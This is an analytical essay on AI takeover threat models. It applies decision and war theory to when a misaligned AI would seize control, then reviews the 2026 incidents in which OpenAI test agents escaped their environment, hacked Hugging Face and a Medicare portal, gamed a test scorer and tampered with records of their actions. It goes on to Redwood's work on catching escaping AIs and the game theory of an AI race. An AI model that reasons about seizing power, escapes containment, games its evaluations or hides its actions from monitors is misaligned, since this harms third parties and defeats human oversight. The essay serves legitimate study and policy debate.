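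*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) shows how the threat of resistance can also give an AI a motive to attack. In its model, an AI earns the same reward in every period until people shut it down. It can instead give up some reward once to seize control, after which nobody can shut it down. Suppose the risk of shutdown is 1% per period and the AI values each period's reward at 99% of the one before. Staying under human control is then worth about 50 periods' reward, and seizing control is worth 99 minus the reward given up. A misaligned AI would therefore give up as much as about 49 periods' reward to seize control. If people never shut it down, it would gain nothing by seizing control.

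Saklakov concludes that if an AI would lose nothing by attacking, no stable peace is possible, because people who understood this would try to shut it down first. But he assumes that takeovers always succeed. In his model, people's resistance gives the AI a reason to attack but can never defeat it, which leaves out most of what critics mean by resistance. Conditions in the model also don't change, so the AI attacks immediately or not at all, rather than waiting.

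Matthew Barnett, who had earlier criticised takeover stories for assuming an inattentive public, thinks their defenders underestimate how much an AI would gain from peace. In a reply to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he pointed out that an AI could sell its labour lawfully and buy "a gargantuan number of paperclips". War is expensive and risky, and other AIs would have reasons to join in against the attacker. So even an easy takeover might not be worthwhile. If trade gets the AI 95% of what conquest would and failure gets it nothing, the threshold for attacking is a 95% chance of winning.

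Another commenter expected an AI with alien goals to put almost no value on any outcome people would call benign. If W and F are both close to zero, the AI has almost nothing to lose, so even a small chance of success would be enough for it to try. Barnett replied to a similar argument that people with different values live side by side without constantly trying to conquer each other. They do, but few people have ever had a realistic chance of conquering everyone else. He also conceded that his argument doesn't cover a peaceful takeover, in which people voluntarily hand over control.

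Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, partly to reduce the risk of catastrophe. This would raise W, since an AI with savings and enforceable contracts has more to lose. It could also raise p, because the AI could spend its wealth on computing power, political influence or robots. In Critch and Tsimerman's machine economy, people lose everything after granting robots legal rights. If the rights raised an AI's threshold for attacking from 30% to 50% but its new wealth raised its chance of success from 25% to 60%, attacking would become worthwhile for the AI when it wasn't before.

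### Long goals, good judgement and cooperation

All of this assumes an AI with goals that extend well beyond its current task. Carlsmith calls this a weak point of the classic arguments. Companies want AIs that finish tasks, and most tasks are short. But some are long, such as helping a firm grow over five years, and training could also leave a model with a longer-term goal than anyone wanted. Ngo and colleagues expect goals to broaden in this way because models already apply what they have learned well outside their training. For example, a model trained to follow instructions in English also followed them in French. That is decent evidence that skills and habits generalise, but much weaker evidence that a model would pursue a plan lasting years.

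The AI must also judge its chances well, and there has been no war between people and AIs for it to learn from. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies a standard theory of war to this problem. War destroys resources, so two sides that agree on their chances of winning can both do better by making a deal. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of resources, each would lose 10 in a war, and both think the chances are even. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both prefer an even split. But if the AI puts its chances at 80% while people still think they are even, the AI will want at least 70 and people at least 40. That adds up to 110, which is more than there is to divide, so they can't make a deal.

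Goldstein thinks such disagreements are particularly likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and the weapons would be new. Even if both sides agree about the current odds, a deal may not last if the AI is getting stronger quickly. People would have reason to fear that it will demand better terms later, and the AI might be unable to promise convincingly that it won't.

AIs' mistakes could also help people. If many AIs estimate their own chances, the first to attack will probably be one that has overestimated them, so early attacks should fail more often than the attackers expect. Defenders of the scenarios can reply that an AI may learn to judge its chances, and to hide, before it becomes capable of taking over, in which case people would have no early failures to learn from. I see no way to settle this by argument alone, because it depends on the order in which future systems acquire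 these skills.

The simplest version of the argument for waiting also assumes a single AI. If several have to cooperate, they must find one another, keep the plan secret and divide what they gain. Two AIs with different goals that expected to split the world equally would each get S = 50. With W = 30 and F = 0, each would need a 60% chance of success, instead of the 30% a single AI would need. Either might also do better by informing on the other.

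Copies of one model are less likely to have this problem, since they may all want the same thing. Carlsmith notes, however, that each could still want power only for itself. Ngo and colleagues worry that AIs meant to supervise each other could collude in messages that people can't read. Models from different companies may also be misaligned in similar ways if the companies train them similarly. Carlsmith is more optimistic about preventing one AI from dominating than about preventing a group from taking over together, because he expects people to need some powerful AIs to keep the others in check. People could also lose control without any conspiracy if each AI stopped obeying them for its own reasons.

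### When sanctions or rivals restrain a stronger AI

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks how a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare would treat people. The AI wants zinc, which people own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. It trades if people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Otherwise the threat of punishment isn't credible, and the AI steals. A government that could switch off a thieving AI might not do so if the country's hospitals and banks depended on it.

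Thompson then assumes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so a patient AI takes less to keep them. Suppose that taking everything gains it 100 now but only 20 in each later period, because people leave, while taking a moderate share gains it 60 every period. It will choose the moderate share if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. Even without rivals, a patient AI can have reason to tax people as a sensible dictator would, because they will produce less if it takes everything. An AI with only one chance to steal might even pay people in advance, if they would otherwise produce no more than they need to live.

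Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He warns that giving AIs short-term goals to make them safe might backfire. Carlsmith holds that short-term goals remove the motive for takeover. The two views are compatible because an impatient AI is less likely to spend years gaining power but more likely to misuse power it already has.

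His optimism depends on people remaining worth taxing. He argues that they would, because a superintelligence would have more valuable things to do than produce zinc. But people also use land and energy. If replacing them with machines gained the AI 70 per period after the initial theft instead of 20, it would not settle for 60, however patient it was. The argument also requires that the rivals compete rather than collude, and that people have somewhere to go. Even where it works, an AI that taxes people without giving them a say has still taken over, although they have avoided extinction.

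Punishment fails in a different way if the gap in power is too large. One critic observed that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because each can do the other serious damage, and that people may have no comparable threat against a vastly stronger AI. Goldstein accepts this limit and restricts his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power. Theories of war don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the ants can't do enough damage to deter them.

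Cappelen and colleagues accept that aligned AIs could protect people by keeping misaligned ones in check, and that people might keep a share of the world's resources if the two groups bargained. But the groups could also fight, and the aligned AIs might be at a disadvantage because making an AI safe may make it less capable.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence might not work on a powerful rogue AI even before the gap becomes that extreme. Once an AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may lose their effect, because failure would no longer be a disaster for it. If copies that survive a failed attempt raise F from 0 to 20, then with S = 100 and W = 30 the threshold falls from 30% to 12.5%, even though people are just as likely to defeat the attack. An AI confined to its developer's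 data centres has much more to lose, so threats are most likely to deter it before it escapes.

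## Whether warnings make people act

An AI that waits until it can win gives people little notice of its attack, so preventing a takeover requires acting on earlier, smaller signs. People have done this with some other dangers. In July 2026, one company's AI agents broke into another company's servers, which provided evidence of how people react to such signs from AI.

### Earlier dangers

In 1974, biologists who had learned to move genes between organisms worried that they might make a dangerous microbe, and agreed to stop the riskiest experiments. They lifted this moratorium on recombinant DNA in 1975, after a conference at Asilomar in California, and replaced it with rules for containing the work. The pause delayed their research by several months. *On AI Doom*, a blog essay about takeover risk, treats the episode as a good example of caution, although the biologists never really feared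 extinction. They also had little to lose, since no company yet sold anything made this way.

Protecting the ozone layer took longer. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned in 1974 that CFCs, a family of gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but governments didn't sign a worldwide treaty, the Montreal Protocol, until 1987. That was 13 years after the warning and two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone above Antarctica. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest could expect to sell the substitutes. Richer countries have since spent billions of dollars helping poorer ones to switch. The treaty worked, but scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone to recover fully until the 2060s.

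The Y2K bug had a fixed deadline. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 software might read the year as 1900. *On AI Doom* estimates that repairs cost $300–600 billion and holds that many systems would have failed without them, although the fears of collapse were overblown. No treaty was needed, because a bank could protect itself by repairing its own software, even if other banks did not repair theirs.

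Decades of expert warnings did not get the United States to stock enough masks before Covid-19. In 2019 the country ranked first in the world for pandemic preparedness, yet according to *On AI Doom* it had 12 million usable N95 masks in stock and needed an estimated 3.5 billion. Buying the rest would have cost perhaps $2 billion. The national stockpile's managers asked for $1 billion, mostly for anthrax and smallpox vaccines, and Congress gave them $700 million.

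On 26 February 2020, when 47 countries had cases, the head of the World Health Organization pointed out that there were fewer than 3,000 cases outside China and warned that calling the outbreak a pandemic would add unjustified fear. American cases were doubling every three days, so a month's delay would multiply them about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Two months later, more than 200,000 people had died and half the world's population was under stay-at-home orders, which cost far more than masks would have.

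Experts warned of all four dangers, so a lack of warning can't explain why people prevented some of them and reacted late to Covid. How easy or rewarding the first step was seems to matter more. Pausing some experiments required little sacrifice, the makers of CFCs had something else to sell, and anyone who fixed a computer benefited. A stockpile of masks costs money for years, helps nobody until a pandemic comes, and wins no votes if none comes. *On AI Doom* adds that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it. The stockpile's director remembered the anthrax attacks that killed five people after 9/11, but no politician had lived through a pandemic as serious and fast as Covid.

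A few companies build the most capable AI, just as a few made CFCs, and some of their own researchers are worried, as the biologists were. But the danger from AI has no fixed date, more capable models have no harmless substitute, and a company that stops developing such models gives up its main business. *People will try to make ASI* also argues that everyone understands why bombs are bad, whereas AI produces money and impressive results until it becomes dangerous.

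Disaster can come close even when everyone understands the danger. The same essay describes how, in 1983, a Soviet satellite reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his commanders it was a false alarm before he could know that it was. *On AI Doom* gives more weight to the decades of diplomacy that have helped to prevent a nuclear war. Both readings are fair, but the diplomacy began after everyone had seen what the weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

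### Two breaches and how long they took to surface

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models were running as agents, carrying out tasks on their own using software tools. They got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were using an improvised message board and sometimes going onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to agents using the message board and decided the test didn't need to stop. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked on 11–13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

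Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not whose system it was, and it had reported the matter to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July pointed OpenAI towards its own agents. OpenAI found the evidence on 20 July and admitted responsibility on 21 July. The agents had meanwhile carried on, and on 19 July some of them broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

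The other breach happened earlier, in June, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach only after the attack on Hugging Face, when it reviewed old test and training runs. Its security team had a record of the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

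On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident low-impact and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute both heard about it on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, a task force and a forensic investigation on 24 September, as described in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

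| Stage | Attack on Hugging Face | Access to the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11 July (start of the peak) | 19 June in Australia (18 June in the US) |
| Victim becomes aware | Within days, unaided | 11 September, from OpenAI's email (84 days) |
| OpenAI knows its agents did it | 20 July (9 days) | By 12 August (up to 54 days) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July (10 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
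| Public learns of the breach | 16 July (5 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
| Public learns who did it | 21 July (10 days) | 24 September (97 days) |

In the Australian case, the public learned of the breach after 97 days. OpenAI had no record of it for about the first 54, then took another 29 to tell anyone in Australia, and the government took the last 14 to tell the public. A delay that long would outlast the roughly two months people have left in *AI 2027* after the memo leaks.

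Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The resistance claim requires people to notice what an AI is doing while they can still interfere. Hugging Face noticed within days, but nobody in Australia did. The country could react only because OpenAI searched its records and disclosed the breach.

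Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, saying its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Axios also lists Meta among the companies whose models had hacked real systems during testing.

### What the companies stopped, and what they released

OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research prototype that had led the attack on Hugging Face, and accepted stricter controls that slowed its research. In August it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and the paused training was preparing OpenAI's latest models for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

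OpenAI then released a more dangerous model, GPT-6 Astra. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it was OpenAI's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI took this as a reason to add safeguards and began the release two days later. *People will try to make ASI* had predicted something like this, arguing that developers are trying to build highly capable AI and so are unlikely to treat success as a warning.

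On 20 September another research model gained internet access it should not have had, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They succeeded, which gave OpenAI a list of flaws to fix before it started training again.

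In October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

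Late in September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer. It later delayed a stage of pre-training, the early phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

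Companies kept releasing models during the training pause. OpenAI lists the release of GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and of GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. It advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A pause in training doesn't prevent such releases, because companies can still release models they have already trained.

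OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 119 days after its admission on 21 July. The two training pauses lasted about 25 of those days, and neither covered all of the company's models. Some other changes have lasted longer. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the share of OpenAI's computing power used for alignment had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". The company was also spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for further incidents, and by then it had notified more than 100 organisations. In November four outside groups began assessing its models and monitoring on site, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

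### What governments did

Some American politicians acted almost as fast as the companies. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

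As introduced, the Kill Switch Act also appears not to cover the attack that prompted it. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that led it.

In early September, House lawmakers also unveiled a bill that would set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI that month and held a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. His call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and a Democratic colleague then introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for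 hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

Some official activity around this time was not a reaction to these breaches. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but according to press reports the inquiry began before OpenAI's admission. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI, takes effect in January 2027, but the state had settled its text by April 2026. Alabama is a clearer case of a state reacting. Its attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. Attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

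Congress could also weaken state regulation of AI. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on advanced AI, would have barred states from adding certain new duties for developers. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting stronger state laws stand.

In Australia, where the harm was smaller, the government set up a task force, reviewed its own systems and began considering compulsory reporting of AI incidents. It also plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Australians were uneasy about AI before they knew about the breach. In an August survey, 44% saw it as a risk and 17% as an opportunity (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

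*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the 3 November US congressional elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The Democrats won both houses and have promised to investigate AI companies, but it is unclear what form the investigations will take. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel because they want to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

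The exit poll is evidence against the idea that the public barely notices AI. But people object to data centres for reasons unrelated to a takeover, such as electricity prices, so the poll can't show how many voters fear a takeover. It also can't test the forecasts in *AI 2027* of how many Americans will name AI as the most important problem, because several issues can strongly influence a person's vote, but that person can name only one as the most important.

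### Catching an AI in the act

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that catching an AI trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it. A worried researcher may find the attempt damning, but colleagues may see it as a glitch or an odd response to an odd test. The company would also have commercial reasons to keep using the AI, since it would not want to lose a valuable product or fall behind rivals, and it could hope to train the behaviour away.

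Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* acknowledges that asking a developer to stop using any model that tries to escape might seem absurdly weak. But *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, also from Redwood, says developers might knowingly keep deploying a model that is scheming against them, while perhaps putting a much larger share of their resources into reducing the risk.

OpenAI's decision of 27 June fits Shlegeris's argument well. Its staff had caught agents using an unauthorised channel but let the test continue, and the attack on Hugging Face peaked two weeks later. The staff could not have known this would happen, and agents posting on a message board are less alarming than agents breaking into another company. But a colleague had reported unauthorised internet access a month before the decision.

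OpenAI's response to the attack fits less neatly. It shut down the prototype, which cost it no sales. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the attack, was on general release by late August. The best evidence against Shlegeris is that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up a planned release before the model had caused a public incident. It did so because the model didn't reliably keep to what users had authorised, a milder fault than trying to escape. The rise in the share of computing power spent on alignment is roughly the shift of resources that Redwood Research thought plausible.

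OpenAI also had a better excuse for carrying on than a developer with a scheming model would have. METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Forlini, their most common reason for joining was curiosity about how the test's automatic scorer worked, which they wanted to trick. They had already found a way to produce the answers and wanted to hide that they had cheated. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

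None of this required an AI with plans for the world. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods. It can look for that fault and correct it, though the correction may only teach models to cheat less visibly. Shlegeris was worried about an AI that works against its developer for reasons of its own, and the 2026 breaches don't show how a company would respond to such an AI.

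### A real response, but a short one

Critics of takeover scenarios can reasonably claim that people responded to the warnings and did not merely follow a script. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done in Australia and nine days in the case of Hugging Face. In September it stopped the affected training run and published an account within about five days. It also reviewed its tests back to November 2025, looking for breaches that nobody had complained about.

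But the strongest measures were brief, and the company that had caused the problem decided when to end them. No regulator had to approve the restart on 1 October. The August measures also failed to prevent the September incident, which came 23 days after OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest training run. Much of the repair work addressed the kind of failure that had just happened, such as agents reaching the internet. That is sensible, but the American stockpile managers also prepared for the kind of emergency they had just seen, anthrax, and the next one was different.

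Both the victim and the culprit also treated the attack as a reason for wider access to AI. OpenAI invited more defenders to apply for its strongest cybersecurity models, and Delangue called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". They may well be right that this would help defence, but it means a warning about AI can increase demand for it, which rarely happened with CFCs.

The breaches were minor compared with the earlier dangers. Nobody died, and in Australia the exposed data was mostly mundane. A critic can argue that such a large response to so little harm is encouraging, and that a worse incident would bring restrictions on the scale of 2020. That seems plausible given the lockdowns. But a misaligned AI, unlike a disease, might hold back until it is strong enough. If the first severe incident is also the takeover, even a huge reaction would come too late.

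The agents of 2026 are mildly reassuring on this point. They tampered with records of their actions, but were reckless enough that Hugging Face caught them within days. As long as AIs misbehave this clumsily, people will keep getting warnings. The prevention claim also depends on people stopping the development of stronger AI, which they had not done by the end of November.

Exame reported on 24 November, citing Axios interviews with more than two dozen people, that OpenAI and Anthropic staff were debating whether to keep their next models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones. The next models had become harder to control in internal tests. Keeping them in-house would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Two days before the report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control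 them. Neither company committed to such a limit, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only the week before, days ahead of Anthropic's stock-market debut.

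## Why a full halt to AI development is hard to coordinate

A full halt would have to include every major developer, but each pause of 2026 covered only one company. Protests, lawsuits, resignations and elections can all happen without leading to a full halt, and a single well-funded group that keeps working may be able to build the dangerous system on its own.

When AI developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one decides for everybody. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls this the "unilateralist's curse". It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each programme independently had a 99% chance of obeying a halt, the chance that all 72 would obey is 0.99⁷², or about 48%. But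 most of them don't have nearly enough money or chips to compete with OpenAI. If only ten could build a dangerous system, the chance that all ten would obey is about 90%. A halt is therefore easier to coordinate while few groups can build the most capable AI, and gets harder as the cost of building it falls.

A halt that exempts anyone may only change who builds the system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that America's leading AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If only the leader stopped, a rival could build a similar system a few months later, and might by then have taken the leader's customers and some of its engineers. The world would gain those months, but a developer less worried about the risks would take the lead.

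Individual researchers can reason in the same way. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger. If the researcher resigns, OpenAI probably builds the AI anyway, and if OpenAI closed, Google would build it. Staying at least brings a six- or seven-figure salary.

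### A game between two states

Suppose two states can each build superintelligence, and each must choose whether to halt or race without knowing what the other will do. If both halt, each gets 4. If either races, there is a probability q of a catastrophe, such as an AI takeover, that gives both −10. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone gets 5 and the other gets 0, but if both race, each gets 1, because they have spent heavily and neither has pulled ahead. These numbers are invented, and different ones would change the thresholds below.

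Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q on average, and the other values follow in the same way:

| A state's choice | If the other state halts | If the other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 4 | −10q |
| Race | 5 − 15q | 1 − 11q |

If the other state halts, racing is the better choice only when 5 − 15q is more than 4, which means q is below 1/15, or about 6.7%. If the other state races, racing is the better choice whenever 1 − 11q is more than −10q, which is true for any q below 1. The other state has already exposed everyone to the catastrophe, so a state that halts gives up the prize without removing the danger.

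When both states put q below 1/15, both race, although each would do better if they both halted. Above 1/15, both halting and both racing are stable outcomes, because neither state gains by switching alone. At q = 20%, each state gets 4 if both halt and −1.2 if both race. A state that stopped racing by itself would get −2, so both governments could understand the danger and still keep racing.

Moving from a race to a mutual halt takes trust. If t is a state's estimate of the chance that the other will halt, halting is the better bet when t is greater than (1 − q)/(14q). That threshold is 64% when q is 10%, 29% when q is 20% and 7% when q is 50%, so greater fear of AI can make up for less trust in the rival. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Amodei as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. With these payoffs, a government that shared his estimate should want a mutual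 halt, but it would have to be more than 64% sure that the other side would comply if it put the risk at 10%, or more than 21% sure if it put the risk at 25%.

A state that dreaded losing the race would need even more trust before it halted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warns that the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. If a state thinks losing the race is as bad as the catastrophe, so that halting alone is worth −10 whatever happens, the trust it needs at q = 20% rises from 29% to 81%.

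A second racer could raise q, contrary to the game's assumption, because competitors may spend less time on safety and two projects can go wrong separately. Let q₁ be the risk with one racer and q₂ the risk with two. Halting is better even against a racing rival if q₂ is greater than (1 + 10q₁)/11. If q₁ is 20%, that threshold is about 27%. Two projects that each had an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would bring the total risk to 36%, so a state should halt even if its rival doesn't. The rival, now racing alone, should halt too. With independent risks above 1/11, or about 9%, "all race" is no longer stable, and the two states don't need to trust each other.

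People who want their own country to win usually believe the opposite, that a careful entrant makes the race safer by beating a careless one. If they are right, q₂ is smaller than q₁ and the case for racing is stronger. Much of the debate over whether a responsible company or country should stay in the race is about this assumption.

Real states may also disagree about q. A government that puts q at 5% will race whatever the other does, and in the basic game the other will then race too, however high its own estimate of q. A government that expects to win may not want a mutual halt. If the leading state valued a two-way race at 4.5 instead of 1, it would prefer the race to a mutual halt at any q below about 3.4%.

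Each side's expectations can keep the race going, so a false belief that the other is racing may be enough to start one. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the American technology industry. But a state that was racing would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of public signs is fairly weak evidence that China is not. Rendall and colleagues also think China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying that it already is.

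In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think game theory explains only part of what AI companies do. They put more weight on optimism, on researchers having got used to extreme risks, and on people who say AI might end the world but don't really feel it. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit percentage chances of catastrophe. If this account is right, critics of takeover stories have some reason for hope, because a frightening enough incident could change how people feel about the risk even if it taught them no new facts.

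### What inspectors could check

States need less trust if they can check on each other. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a secret racer early, and if they do, the other state races too. Even a state that saw no danger (q = 0) would get 5(1 − d) + d = 5 − 4d by cheating, which is less than 4 if d is above 25%. Imperfect inspections can therefore deter cheating, but only if they can catch a cheater before it wins.

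Training the most capable AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and a large share of the world's supply comes from Taiwan. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that AI companies want somebody to defuse the race but wrongly think it can't be done. He argued that if nobody could get "giant piles of chips" and the energy for new data centres, the race could not continue at anything like its current pace. Large data centres are also hard to conceal because they need a lot of land, power and cooling.

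Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, whose scarcity let governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They suggest tracking shipments and stocks, building in a feature that reports each chip's location, and verifying that owners have taken obsolete chips out of use. Their main aim is to keep chips away from terrorists and small rogue states, but anyone enforcing a halt would need the same records. Amodei has endorsed a proposal for closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad, and on 30 November American lawmakers were negotiating whether to add it to a defence bill that must pass by the end of 2026.

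Counting chips works less well as AI methods improve. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If the number of chips needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, which would fit in an ordinary office building. A lasting halt would therefore have to cover research as well as large training runs, and research is much harder to detect.

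A state could also use chips that nobody has counted. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. Nvidia's sales records would not include Chinese-made chips, so export limits that encourage China to make its own could leave inspectors with a less complete count.

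Finding a data centre doesn't reveal its purpose, because from outside, chips that answer customers' questions look much like chips that train a new model. Under most versions of a halt, people would keep using existing AI, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing, and companies would worry that inspections would expose their secrets. Governments would object even more strongly to inspections of military sites. But if a treaty exempted those sites, development could move there, out of sight of the press and most safety researchers. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about Agent-4 only because somebody leaks a memo, and such a leak would be less likely in a secret military programme.

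At present outsiders can't even check a single company's pause. When Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved a training run from November to January, the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new run begin. The post accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay to investors in a filing before its stock-market debut, and false statements in such filings carry legal risk. Similar penalties could help verify a national slowdown, but they would be little use against a foreign government.

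### A treaty or a threat of sabotage

Yudkowsky and Soares campaign for the strictest kind of treaty. All large collections of advanced chips would have to be kept where an international authority could monitor them, and owning more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring would be illegal. The treaty would also ban research into more powerful and efficient AI methods, to address algorithmic progress. If a state built an unmonitored data centre and ignored all warnings, the treaty's members would have to be willing to destroy it, even if the state had nuclear weapons.

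The main objection is that enforcement would be extremely intrusive and could cause a war. Inspectors would need access to universities, businesses and military bases worldwide, and the research ban would apply even to people who have never used a large data centre. Rendall and colleagues question whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. They compare plans for an international AI authority with the 1946 proposals to put atomic energy under international control, which failed partly because the United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first.

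Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the demands of a halt seem excessive only to people who doubt the danger. A government that expected everyone to die would accept almost anything, including inspectors. They are also unimpressed by engineers who say that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. If Anyone Builds It argues that somebody who really believed both outcomes were horrible would at least bring up a treaty. That is a fair point about the engineers' sincerity, but it doesn't make a treaty easier to enforce.

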